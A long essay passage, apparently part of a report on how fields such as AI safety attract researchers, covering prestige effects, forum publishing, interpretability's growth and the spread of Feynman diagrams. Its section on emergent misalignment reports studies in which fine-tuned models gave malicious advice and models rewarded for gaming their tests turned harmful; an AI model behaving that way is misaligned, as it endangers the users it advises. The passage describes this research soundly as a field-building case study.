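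Muehlhauser is very unsure how much any of this slowed the two fields down. They may have stayed small because their central claims are doubtful. If nobody can revive a frozen person, more technical work would have produced few impressive results, and more tactful advocates would have done no better. The history shows that scientists in neighbouring fields can make a subject dangerous to a career, but it doesn't show that publishing papers first would have saved either field.

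Law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, is another of his cases, and bad manners did little harm there. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, recalled that Richard Posner would study family law for six weeks and then write articles explaining why everyone in the field was "100 percent wrong". The experts would reply that they had been only 80 percent wrong. Baird joked that he got tenure for telling bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. A major law review once accepted an article of his four days after he had the idea for it.

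A young legal scholar could therefore be promoted for work that insulted a whole specialism, because the arguments were good and the specialists could follow them. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had established law and economics, other law schools felt pressure to keep up. But the movement also had an organiser, Henry Manne, who ran economics courses for law professors and judges, and a foundation that paid for centres at elite schools, so we can't credit its success to good articles alone.

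### Prestige can attract people or keep them out

Larger studies of science have measured how prestige affects the people nearby, with mixed results. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) studied what happens to a topic after someone known for it wins a prize. They linked 405 prizes, awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 topics on which the winners had published at least ten papers. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same pace for ten years before the prize, as measured by papers, citations, newcomers and prominent scientists.

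Ten years after the prize, the winning topics were gaining 37% more newcomers than the matched ones. Newcomers are people publishing on the topic for the first time, and nearly half of them were beginners whose first-ever publication was on it. The winning topics also had 55% more continuing researchers and 47% more stars, meaning scientists among the most cited 5% of their discipline.

Growth was stronger when the prize rewarded recent work. In Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*, Brian Uzzi says this is because such a prize gives people a sense that a boom is coming. Money seems to have mattered less. Growth was only slightly stronger after prizes that came with money, and among the 2,853 topics with funding from the US National Institutes of Health, the number of grants stayed flat after the prize.

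Jin and colleagues don't claim that prizes caused the growth. A committee of experts might foresee a topic's growth before it shows up in the number of papers, and matching topics on their past growth would not correct for that. Also, about 40% of the winning topics did not outgrow their matched group.

Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart (2018), in *Status Spillovers*, found nearly the opposite for research very close to the winner's. They studied 393 scientists appointed as investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a great honour for a mid-career American life scientist. They collected 23,336 older papers on almost the same subjects as the appointees' recent work, and paired each with a random paper on an unrelated subject from the same journal issue. Citations to the two groups had followed the same trend before the appointments. Afterwards, the papers close to the appointees' work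 received about 7% fewer citations a year than the comparison group implied, and their citation rate never recovered.

The drop was steepest in citations from other papers in the same narrow area. Researchers who still cited the neighbouring papers tended to work on slightly more distant questions. Reschke and colleagues suspect that scientists come to see the area as the winner's territory and build their reputations elsewhere.

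These findings are compatible because one study counted people entering a whole topic, while the other counted citations to existing papers in a small part of a topic. After a prize, many newcomers may join the topic but cite the winner instead of closely related work, and avoid the problem the winner worked on.

An exception in the Howard Hughes data matters more for a young field than the average does. In the 20% to 30% of areas with the fewest citations or the least prestigious journals, an appointment raised attention to neighbouring papers. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) found a similar pattern in the winners' own earlier papers. Citations rose only slightly and briefly after the honour, but they rose more when a paper's quality was uncertain or the winner had been less eminent.

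Prestige seems to help a field most when people can't easily tell whether its work is good. This was probably true of AI safety in 2016, when one paper from a respected group could lend credibility to the whole subject. It is less clearly true now that major conferences regularly accept safety papers.

The best evidence that star scientists can keep others out of a field comes from studying the field after they die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared 3,076 small subfields where these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive. After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% less in the subfield, relative to the comparison subfields, while everyone else published 8.6%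 more. Within five years, the extra papers had made up for the lost ones.

Most of the extra papers came from outsiders who had done little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The stars had apparently not been blocking them on purpose, since in their last five years only three of the 452 had sat on grant review panels and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge such an accomplished person, because nearly all the new entry followed the deaths of the most eminent stars. Entry also looked weaker where the remaining researchers formed a tight group or shared a narrow set of ideas, though these differences were not statistically significant.

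The newcomers did not publish more in total, so they had moved from other subjects. This is a loss to those subjects, but a field trying to recruit aims to draw established researchers away from other work. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the result to sciences structured differently from the life sciences, where most researchers cluster in small and fairly separate subfields. AI safety has a few very large employers, which may have more influence over the field than any single professor.

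A famous result can persuade newcomers that a subject is respectable, but also that someone else already dominates it. In AI safety, that may be a company. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the most advanced models, and that work done without access to those models can feel less relevant. An excellent paper on a company's private model might convince a doctoral student that the subject is serious, but also that only the company's staff can work on it. A paper on a model that anyone can download should discourage students less.

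### Whether academics see the work

Results can improve a field's standing only among people who come across them. Safety researchers self-publish much of their work, often on LessWrong, a rationalist community forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. They have argued for years about whether this hides the work from academics, and the debate continued in the Transformer article around the end of 2025.

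Some of the criticism comes from inside the field. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, an interviewer asked 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024 what mistakes the AI safety community had made. Eight brought up insularity. Two of them wanted more contact with academia because work shared only on forums gets less peer review and misses talent in the wider machine learning community. Two others objected to jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which can make the field look like a cult. The sample was not representative, but the interviewees had every reason to think well of the field. One of them, Richard Ngo, thought AI safety should seek legitimacy by being open, explaining the risks legibly and putting competence first.

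Academics who do find the forums may be put off by them. Transformer notes that technical posts on LessWrong sit beside posts about transhumanism, and quotes Krueger as saying that some established researchers place the forum's writers at "the peak of 'mount stupid'", where people know little but are very confident. Even people who work on alignment professionally can join the Alignment Forum only after existing members come to trust them, usually because of their posts on LessWrong, so a professor with twenty years of publications would start with little standing.

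The usual defence of self-publishing is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Machine learning researchers in general also self-publish, posting preprints long before a conference accepts them. But a preprint looks like a paper, and academics know how to cite it and list it on a CV, whereas a forum post with the same result may do nothing for its author's career. Some projects have tried to combine the two, such as Distill, a peer-reviewed online journal that published much early interpretability work.

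People also give reasons other than speed for not publishing in the usual places. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia, they tended to say that they were too busy, didn't know how to write a machine learning paper, or already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Researchers who believe the last of these have little reason to write for people outside that group, and research written for colleagues is unlikely to bring many new people into the field.

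Still, insularity has not kept students away. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and applications to the MATS fellowship rose about twentyfold in three years, though progress in AI may explain much of that. If self-publishing does harm, the harm is more likely to show among senior academics, who decide which topics their students may pursue and whom their departments hire. It may also be limited to technical work. One reader of the Transformer article argued that the article's criticisms apply much less to AI governance.

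Some newcomers prefer forums to journals. In the replies to *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post urging safety researchers to make their work legible to academics, someone who had just moved over from neuroscience called the forum's way of publishing "far superior to a journal on the whole". They wrote that experts discuss journal articles in private, while on LessWrong the discussion is public and nobody has to wait for reviewers. This is a fair point, but it comes from someone who had already found the forum and was willing to publish there. The replies don't include the views of academics who have never heard of LessWrong, or who looked once and left.

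## How worked examples let newcomers begin, as in interpretability

A student who has found a workable problem in a respectable field may still not know how to begin. Papers mostly report results and rarely explain how the researchers chose what to measure, or why they distrusted a graph that looked too good. Scientists usually learn that judgment by reproducing finished research and then trying the same approach on a slightly different problem.

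### What Kuhn meant by an exemplar

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that research traditions grow out of particular achievements, such as Newton's *Opticks*, Franklin's work on electricity and Lavoisier's on chemistry. Each was "sufficiently unprecedented" to win a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and "sufficiently open-ended" to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Kuhn called these achievements paradigms. He put more weight on the narrower idea of an exemplar after a critic complained that he used "paradigm" for many different things.

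According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, an exemplar gives researchers new puzzles, ways of attacking them, and a standard for judging the answers. They judge a new solution by how closely it resembles the old one, and Kuhn thought nobody could reduce that sense of resemblance to rules. Exemplars make research much less daunting for a beginner, because someone working on a familiar type of puzzle can expect a fair chance of solving it and expects success to depend mostly on their own ability. Before Newton, some students of optics thought that light was particles given off by objects and others thought that it came partly from the eye, so each school had to argue for its foundations before it could make progress.

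Kuhn's account supports growing a field through research less strongly than it first appears to. The followers he describes came from rival schools, so most of them already studied the subject. He also thought that students usually meet exemplars in textbooks, during a long and rather rigid education. The classic works taught students directly only until there were textbooks. Teachers can use an exemplar, but Kuhn gives little reason to expect that it will train people on its own.

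### Olah's plan for interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the best case for the claim that worked examples let newcomers begin, partly because one of its founders planned to recruit people with them. In 2019 Chris Olah, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, led OpenAI's Clarity team, which studied the insides of neural networks. After a long exchange with Olah, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2019) wrote down his thinking in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. In the comments, Olah called the post "a pretty accurate description" of his views, but gave much of the credit to a wider group of researchers around Distill, the online journal he had founded.

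Olah hoped that developers would one day inspect a model before releasing it and throw it out if it had learned something dangerous. He also wanted to change machine learning itself, so that many researchers would study how their systems worked instead of trying things until a benchmark score went up. That would take a lot of people, some of whom could be machine learning researchers who switched, while the rest would have to come from elsewhere.

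He thought interpretability would attract people already in machine learning for three reasons. It needed little computing power, which would matter more and more as only a few companies could afford to train the largest models. Hardly anyone had worked on it, so he expected impressive results to be fairly easy to get for the next few years. It also appealed to people who had gone into science to understand things and got little chance to do so while chasing benchmark scores.

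Olah's idea for bringing in outsiders was to convert neuroscientists and systems biologists to interpretability. They already trace connections in brains and cells, and they know what counts as good evidence for a claim about what a circuit does. In return they would get funding, easy publishable results and much simpler experiments. A neuroscientist can record only a small part of a living brain, while an interpretability researcher can read every number in a network, change one of them and run the same input again.

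Nearly all of this is about what doing the work would be like. A neuroscientist could accept Olah's offer without worrying about AI, so the plan is a good test of whether research alone can recruit people.

The main obstacle was getting academic credit. Machine learning departments hired and promoted people for conference papers, and conferences mostly favoured new benchmark records, which put researchers whose questions had no benchmark at a disadvantage. Distill was meant to act as an "adapter". It looked enough like an academic journal for people to cite it, but it published explanations, visualisations and interactive diagrams that a normal conference would have rejected.

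Little more than a year after its formal launch, Distill had attracted over a million readers and its papers averaged 23 citations, according to the Open Access Tracking Project's *Distill Update 2018*. In the full editorial, Distill (2018) described its main service as legitimising unusual kinds of research and "providing an example of what is possible", which is close to what Kuhn meant by an exemplar.

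### What happened to Distill

In March 2020 Olah and several colleagues began publishing *Circuits*, a series of Distill articles about an image classifier called InceptionV1. They worked out what each neuron responded to, then followed the connections to see how the network built complicated detectors out of simple ones. Hubinger gives an example that the Clarity team had found in many networks. To recognise a dog, the network detects dogs facing left and dogs facing right separately and then combines the two. Readers can check this in the weights and look for the same pattern in another network or with another animal.

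Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher who reviewed Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared, was intrigued by the argument that small groups could do this work even as models grew. But he doubted that people could keep inspecting all the neurons and weights by hand as networks got larger. He also thought that writing a Distill article still took too much effort for the reward, compared with other things an ambitious machine learning researcher could do.

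In July 2021 the journal Distill (2021) announced in *Distill Hiatus* that it would stop publishing for a year and perhaps for good. Its editors no longer believed that a journal changed how universities gave credit. They thought open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while publication in Distill didn't sway conservative ones. They also thought authors had been held back by the enormous amount of work the articles took and by how few people could do both the science and the design, rather than by the lack of a venue.

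The editors' other reasons are more relevant to recruitment. They wrote that "the largest function of Distill is providing feedback and mentorship", which readers of the finished articles couldn't see. On some early articles they had spent more than 50 hours helping with diagrams, writing and explanation. This work was unpaid and on top of their jobs, and several volunteers burned out. It was also an inefficient way to mentor people, because the help often came after an author had settled the basis of the article. An editor might coach an author for weeks and then have to reject the work. Some editors had contributed enough to be co-authors, but accepting looked corrupt and declining seemed a waste.

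Sam Greydanus described the same thing from the author's side in a blog post about his Distill article, *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020). He reread a textbook, spent a lot of time at a whiteboard, and deleted the whole draft and started again a couple of times. He thought the process would make anyone a better researcher. He also wrote that writing for Distill "is not an individual pursuit", because he had worked with Olah and other editors throughout. Greydanus later helped draft the hiatus announcement, so Distill did bring him in, but with a good deal of coaching.

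The journal Distill is poor evidence that good papers can replace teachers, because its polished articles came partly from intensive teaching. It ran short of mentors' time while it still had enough readers.

### Small models that anyone could train

By then Olah had left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic, where a new team applied the same approach to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published at the end of 2021, the team studied language models with only one or two layers, trained in the same way as large ones. In the two-layer models they found what they called induction heads. Suppose "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and the word "Harry" turns up again later. An induction head finds what followed the earlier "Harry" and raises the probability of "Potter". In a second paper in 2022, the team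 argued that larger models also contain induction heads, and that these heads account for much of the models' ability to pick up patterns from a prompt.

These papers come closer to Kuhn's description than *Circuits* does. Few people had expected anyone to find a readable procedure inside a language model. The procedure was also simple enough to explain in three sentences, and the obvious next question was what all the other parts of the model were doing.

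The same team's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) contains an experiment that a newcomer can repeat in an afternoon on a laptop. Its network receives five numbers, each standing for some feature of the input, such as whether a picture contains a wheel. It has to squeeze them into two numbers and then reconstruct the original five. In symbols it computes

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x is the list of five inputs, W is a table of weights with two rows and five columns, b is a list of five constants, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Training adjusts W and b to make the squared differences between x and x′ as small as possible, with more weight on some features than on others.

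The experimenter then varies how often the features are present. If all five are always present, the network keeps the two most important ones and ignores the rest. If each is absent 80% of the time, it stores four features as two pairs, and the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, and a plot of the weights shows a pentagon. Anthropic called this superposition, meaning that a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

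A simpler case with two features and one stored number shows why rarity matters. The network stores the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one. If the first is 0.8 and the second is absent, the stored number is 0.8 and the network recovers both correctly. If the second is also present, at 0.5, the stored number is 0.3 and the network gets both wrong. If each feature is independently present 10% of the time, with a value spread evenly between 0 and 1, both are present only 1% of the time, and the average squared error is about 0.003. Storing only the first feature and always guessing the average for the second gives an error of about 0.031, roughly nine times as much. If both features are always present, sharing the number gives four times as much error as storing only the first.

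A beginner who has reproduced the pentagon can immediately vary the experiment, for example by making two of the features tend to occur together, or by having the network compute something with its inputs as well as store them. Each variation is a small research question that can be answered with a graph, and the original paper shows what a convincing graph looks like. The experiment also mattered for the wider subject, because if large models do the same thing, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated features, and examining neurons one by one may not be enough to understand the model.

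It also suggested a remedy. In 2023 Anthropic and a separate group of researchers both published work on sparse autoencoders, which try to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that represents the internal activity of a language model as a much longer list of features. Training rewards it for reconstructing the activity accurately and penalises it for using many features at once. If it works, each feature should respond to one thing that a person can name. For a couple of years, a great many other researchers tried the method on a new model or a different layer, or with a slightly altered penalty.

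### Tools, problem lists and courses

A field grew up around a few strong papers, but other people spent those years making the papers usable. The field's growth is therefore weaker evidence for the comparative claim than it would otherwise be.

Neel Nanda, who had learned interpretability in Olah's team at Anthropic, was probably the most important person in helping newcomers begin. He wrote TransformerLens, a free software library that lets a user load an open language model, read the numbers inside it at any point and change them. Without something like it, a student who wanted to look for induction heads had to write a lot of fiddly code first. At the end of 2022 he also published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a list mainly for people new to the field. The problems ranged from introductory exercises to projects that could become serious papers, and he included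 resources and research advice. Several of the categories, such as toy language models and superposition, continue directly from one of the Anthropic papers.

Nanda was open about recruiting. In a talk, *Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, he called the talk "in part an ad" for the list and said his main goal was to excite people. He also pointed listeners to a guide for anyone who found the subject interesting but didn't know what to do next. The talk and the guide are outreach, but they would have had little to offer without the papers.

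Courses followed, including one from ARENA, a programme that trains people for technical work in AI safety. Its students find induction heads themselves with Nanda's library. MATS reports that some fellows in its summer 2024 cohort spent ten weeks in Berkeley on mechanistic interpretability, and that one went on to co-found Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. Those tools make it easier for later newcomers to start, so a fellowship can also help grow a field through research.

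Credit is hard to divide between the papers and the tools, courses and mentors, because each depended on the others. The papers came first and gave the tools and courses their content. Nobody could have written 200 problems about transformer circuits before someone had found one. The tools cut the time needed for a first experiment from weeks to hours. Mentors told beginners when a result was boring or an interpretation was wishful, which neither the papers nor the tools could do.

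The timing also doesn't show whether the list and the software made the difference. The first academic workshop took place more than four years after the first *Circuits* article but only about a year and a half after Nanda's list. That is consistent with the list and the software mattering most, but ChatGPT came out a month before the list did. A student who became curious about language models that winter had good papers, a free library and a beginner's guide, and might have managed with any two of them.

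By January 2025 the subject had grown too large for one person to list its open problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has 29 authors, including Nanda and several university professors.

### How much the field grew

In 2019, Olah's team and their friends at other institutions did most of the work. The best later figures come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, a one-day event attached to large machine learning conferences. The organisers' announcement of the first one, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, called it "a lagging indicator" of the subject's growing academic legitimacy. The second, at the end of 2025, drew over 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. There are now also regional meetings. The third New England workshop, NEMI, took place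 at Boston University in August 2026 and welcomed everyone from graduate students to established experts.

Submissions to the main workshop grew even faster. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, give these figures:

| Workshop | Submissions |
|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | 143 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 320 |
| ICML 2026 | 801 |

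The last jump is misleading. Arditi and colleagues, who chaired the workshop, kept finding abstracts they could not understand after three readings, so they ran every submission through a detector for AI-written text and found that such text had become much more common. The share of single-author papers rose from 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and these papers looked more AI-generated than average. So did papers by people who were first author on more than one submission, including one person who was first author on six. The chairs rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review for incomprehensible abstracts or badly fabricated references.

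Leaving out all single-author papers roughly corrects for AI-written submissions. About 130 submissions remain for 2024 and about 600 for 2026, still more than a fourfold increase in two years. This correction also excludes lone newcomers who have read the papers and done an experiment, who are exactly the people the claim predicts, and it misses AI-written papers submitted by groups. The chairs note that all the major AI conferences are growing roughly exponentially, and they don't try to separate the causes.

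Some of the growth also comes from relabelling existing work. The 2024 organisers welcomed any work on understanding the inside of models, even if it wasn't "traditional" mechanistic interpretability. David Bau, one of that year's speakers, had begun studying what individual units in image networks respond to before the *Circuits* articles appeared. Academics like him adopted a popular label for research they were already doing, much as the followers Kuhn describes came over from rival schools. That helps a field, but it doesn't mean the worked examples brought these academics into interpretability, let alone into AI safety.

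Even after all these deductions, interpretability grew from one team and its friends in 2019 to several hundred people at a single workshop six years later. The figures for the first three years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* show no comparable growth. Few would deny that interpretability attracted many people, though some researchers now think it attracted more than its value for safety justifies.

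### A result that spread within months

Interpretability took years to grow, and a field that expects powerful AI soon may not have that long. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and several colleagues reported a result they called emergent misalignment, which spread much faster. Betley and Evans work at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley that Evans started in 2022.

The group found this by accident while studying how much models know about their own behaviour, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). It collected 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the AI replies with code that has a security hole, without any hint that something is wrong. It then fine-tuned GPT-4o on them, which means it trained the finished model a little further on this small set. When asked to rate itself out of 100, the new model gave the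 security of its code 15 and its own alignment 40.

The second number was odd, since the training data contained only code. Betley mentioned it to his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, but the model refused. The group then tried harmless questions, such as what to do when bored, and the model recommended taking expired medicine. It suggested muffins with antifreeze to someone fed up with her husband. The model gave clearly malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while ordinary GPT-4o almost never did.

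The experiment also had good controls, which *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes. Models did not turn malicious when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a purpose such as teaching a class. The second control is cleverer because the code is just as bad and only the apparent purpose differs. It suggests that the models that did turn malicious had learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly hand over bad code.

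This finding has both of Kuhn's features. It was surprising enough that people outside the field heard about it, and it left the main question open. "We don't think we have a full explanation of why this happens," Evans told Quanta Magazine. It was also easy to repeat. A newcomer needs a few thousand examples, a short list of questions and a second model to mark the answers. Evans and colleagues had shown that the effect occurs in open models too, so newcomers don't need access to a company's private systems. Later researchers produced the effect by training only an adapter, a tiny set of extra weights attached to a model that otherwise stays fixed.

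The first follow-ups took about four months. In June 2025 a group at Imperial College London reported that training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or tips on extreme sports had the same effect, with the models giving malicious answers 40% of the time. The same month, OpenAI researchers traced the behaviour to a "misaligned persona" that the model had picked up in its original training, and showed that a little more fine-tuning could reverse it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) in November 2026. By then, other groups had produced the effect by rewarding models for gaming their tests, and by training them on examples that each look innocent, such as answers that express odd tastes in art.

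Much of this work follows the original closely and changes one thing, which is how Kuhn thought people learn from exemplars. For instance, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked why a model misbehaves on some questions and not others. They found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicts how badly it will answer afterwards. *Follow the Gradient* tests whether the training examples and the harmful answers push a model's weights in similar directions.

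People who copy a worked example also copy its faults. Domingues and colleagues point out that most later studies kept the original way of measuring the effect, in which a model scores answers to a few dozen questions, sometimes fewer than ten, and the researchers report a single rate. That rate changes with the questions, the judge and the cut-off, and researchers who rely on it can mistake a model that has become stupid for one that has become malicious. Each group also used its own combination of data and models, so the rival explanations have not been tested against each other. Domingues and colleagues propose a replacement with 3,202 test items for eight kinds of bad behaviour. They applied it to eight open models and 13 training sets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. The replacement took more than a year and a half to appear.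 With a mentor who knew about measurement, some of the earlier groups might have noticed the problem sooner.

Emergent misalignment probably spread faster than interpretability had because many more people already had the skills to work on it. Hardly anyone in 2020 had the skills or software to look for circuits, whereas thousands of people in 2025 knew how to fine-tune a language model. Many of the quickest followers already worked on safety, at OpenAI, Anthropic or Truthful AI itself, so the speed is better evidence of how fast a result can redirect researchers than of how many it recruits. The Imperial College study also had an experienced MATS mentor, Neel Nanda, as a co-author.

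The later academic papers are more likely to reflect real recruitment. Domingues and colleagues work at ETH Zürich, and at least some of them might never have studied misalignment if the experiment had been expensive or dull. But three of the six authors are listed as supervisors, so the newcomers had guidance even with an example this easy to copy.

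## Why ideas spread slowly without teachers

Many of the newcomers who had worked examples to copy also had mentors or courses. If newcomers nearly always need someone to train them, a field can grow only as fast as its members can teach, even if its papers are excellent. The best evidence for this comes from physics after 1948, when a technique that transformed the field spread almost entirely from person to person.

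### How physicists learned Feynman diagrams

Quantum electrodynamics is the theory of how light and electrically charged particles interact. Two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, the particles of light, and physicists add up a contribution for every way the exchange could happen. Each additional photon makes the contribution over a hundred times smaller, so the first few contributions should be enough. But in the 1930s even the first round of corrections meant tracking hundreds of pieces of algebra, and the answers kept coming out infinite.

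Richard Feynman found a way to organise the work. A physicist draws each possible exchange as a few lines, and every line and junction stands for one factor in an equation. For instance, nine drawings cover all the ways two electrons can exchange two photons.

The historian David Kaiser, in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, describes how much trouble physicists had with the diagrams at first. Feynman presented them in the spring of 1948 at a private meeting of 28 theorists in Pennsylvania. He spoke late in the day, after a very long lecture by Julian Schwinger of Harvard, who had a rival method without diagrams. Niels Bohr, Paul Dirac and Edward Teller kept interrupting, and nobody seemed able to follow. Hans Bethe, Feynman's senior colleague at Cornell and a world expert on the subject, repeatedly had to ask for coaching. Robert Marshak of Rochester had to ask Feynman to do calculations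 for him.

Clear papers soon followed. Freeman Dyson, a young English theorist, spent much of 1948 talking with Feynman and then Schwinger, and showed that their methods were mathematically equivalent. He wrote two articles that gave the step-by-step rules the audience in Pennsylvania had wanted for drawing the diagrams and turning them into equations. Both came out months before Feynman's own papers, and for years physicists cited them more often than Feynman's.

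Yet Dyson did more to spread the diagrams by teaching than by writing. In the autumn of 1948 he joined 11 other young theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. They spent much of the term in a single office, where Dyson taught the others to use the diagrams and organised joint calculations. They then took jobs at universities elsewhere and trained students of their own.

Between 1949 and 1954, 114 authors used Feynman diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. The Princeton group and the students and colleagues its members had trained submitted more than 80% of the articles. All but two of the remaining authors had dealt directly with Feynman. More than 80% of the authors were still graduate students or postdocs when they began using the diagrams, and Kaiser concludes that older physicists "simply did not 're-tool'".

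People who wanted to use the diagrams would have looked for someone who knew them anyway, so these figures alone don't prove that they needed a teacher. Departments without such contacts are better evidence, because they received the same journals but still weren't using the diagrams years after the instructions were in print. Fritz Rohrlich, one of Dyson's first converts, advised a graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania to find another topic or leave graduate school, because nobody from the Princeton network was in town to help. A reviewer of Kaiser's book *Drawing Theories Apart* in *Physics Today* attributed Feynman's difficulties partly to the kind of knowledge involved, since people learn a skill more easily in person than from articles.

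Feynman diagrams also changed as teachers passed them on. Students at Cornell increasingly drew them like one another and less like students at Columbia or Chicago did. More than half of the early American articles applied them to nuclear particles, for which Dyson's rules didn't strictly work. So teachers influenced both how many people used the technique and what they used it for.

Students today have much better help than readers of the *Physical Review* had. Interpretability papers come with code, videos and exercises, and a beginner who gets stuck can ask a chatbot. This help may replace some of what a postdoc in the next office used to do, but probably not all of it, since beginners also need someone to tell them that a project isn't worth doing. Still, Kaiser's history is weaker evidence about a technique that readers can test on a laptop than about one that took years to master with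 pencil and paper.

### An epidemic model of an idea

In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias, Kaiser and a colleague (2005) modelled this history mathematically. They went through the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union page by page, counting users of the diagrams. Citations would have been a misleading measure, because many early authors cited Feynman or Dyson without using the diagrams, and many later ones used the diagrams without citing either. The researchers then fitted models of the kind that epidemiologists use for infectious diseases.

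The simplest of their models that includes a period of learning puts everyone into one of three groups:

- S is the number of susceptible people, who could take up the idea but have not yet met it through an adopter.
- E is the number of exposed people, who have met the idea and are still learning it.
- I is the number of adopters, who use the idea and can pass it on (the letter stands for "infected").

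N is the total of all three. The groups change over time as follows:

dS/dt = Λ − βSI/N − μS

dE/dt = βSI/N − εE − μE

dI/dt = εE − μI

Λ (lambda) is the number of new susceptible people arriving each year, such as first-year graduate students. β (beta) is the number of people one adopter would start on the idea each year if everyone else were susceptible, which equals an adopter's contacts per year multiplied by the chance that a contact succeeds. The fraction S/N lowers this rate as fewer people remain to be reached. ε (epsilon) is the rate at which learners become adopters, so 1/ε is the average time to adoption. μ (mu) is the rate at which people leave.

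The best fits gave these values:

| | United States | Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible people at the start | 479 | 30 | 3 |
| People already learning at the start | 61 | 12 | 3 |
| New susceptible people per year (Λ) | 45 | 12 | 18 |
| People started per adopter per year (β) | 1.0 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Average time to adoption (1/ε) | 3.9 years | 5 months | 7 months |
| Average time before leaving (1/μ) | 40 years | 26 years | 15 years |
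| People one adopter would eventually convert | 38 | 150 | 53 |

The last row assumes that the adopter never runs out of susceptible people. The figures are far higher than for most diseases because physicists can teach a technique for decades, while people with measles are infectious for days.

Japan's high contact rate fits its history. In Japan, Sin-Itiro Tomonaga had already developed a method close to Schwinger's, and Japanese theorists visited Princeton while Dyson was working out the techniques. At home they founded an Elementary Particle Theory Group in 1948, whose informal newsletter carried news of the diagrams. The university system then grew tenfold from 1949, and young physicists took the diagrams to new departments. The United States had far more physics students, since enrolments there were doubling about every six years.

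The Cold War cut off Soviet physicists' informal contact with American physicists just before the diagrams appeared. Lev Landau, who ran Moscow's most influential seminar, refused to discuss them and told an interested student that chasing such fashions would be "immoral". Soviet physicists began using the diagrams at a comparable pace only after long face-to-face meetings with Americans resumed in the mid-1950s.

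Some of the fitted numbers are hard to believe. The Soviet contact rate comes out higher than the American one, the reverse of what the history suggests. In the fit, the Soviet start is slow because only about three people were susceptible in 1952, though the country was training physicists at nearly the American rate. Bettencourt and colleagues admit that learning times of five to eight months are too short, because most of the papers came from graduate students who had trained for a few years. The 40 years before an American adopter leaves is the longest time they allowed, and six years of data are too few to estimate it well.

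The researchers preferred a larger model that included sceptics, such as Landau, and repeated contact between learners and adopters, partly because it matched what Kaiser already knew. It reduced the average error in the American curve from about 2.0 authors to 1.5, but made little difference for Japan and none for the Soviet Union. Across all three countries, they knew of only one case in which a few physicists had learned Feynman diagrams adequately from articles or textbooks alone.

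The evidence that teachers mattered comes from this history, not from how well the models fit. All these models assume that people learn the idea only from other people, with no term for a reader who learns it from a paper, so the curves can't test whether papers recruit people.

### What changes the number of adopters after five years

Suppose the model is roughly right and a new field has ten adopters. Nobody leaves, and the supply of potential recruits never runs low. Each adopter talks seriously with five people a year, one of whom starts learning, so β is 1. Learning takes two years on average, so ε is 0.5.

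After a while, learners and adopters both grow at the same rate, g, which satisfies

g(g + ε) = εβ

With these numbers, g is 0.5 and the field has 81 adopters after five years. If each adopter talks with ten people instead of five, β rises to 2 and g to 0.78. The same happens if each adopter still talks with five people but the idea is so attractive that two of the five start learning.

| Change | Adopters after five years |
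|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| Twice as many contacts | 308 |
| An idea twice as persuasive | 308 |
| Learning takes one year instead of two | 159 |
| Ten more people a year start learning from a paper alone | 152 |

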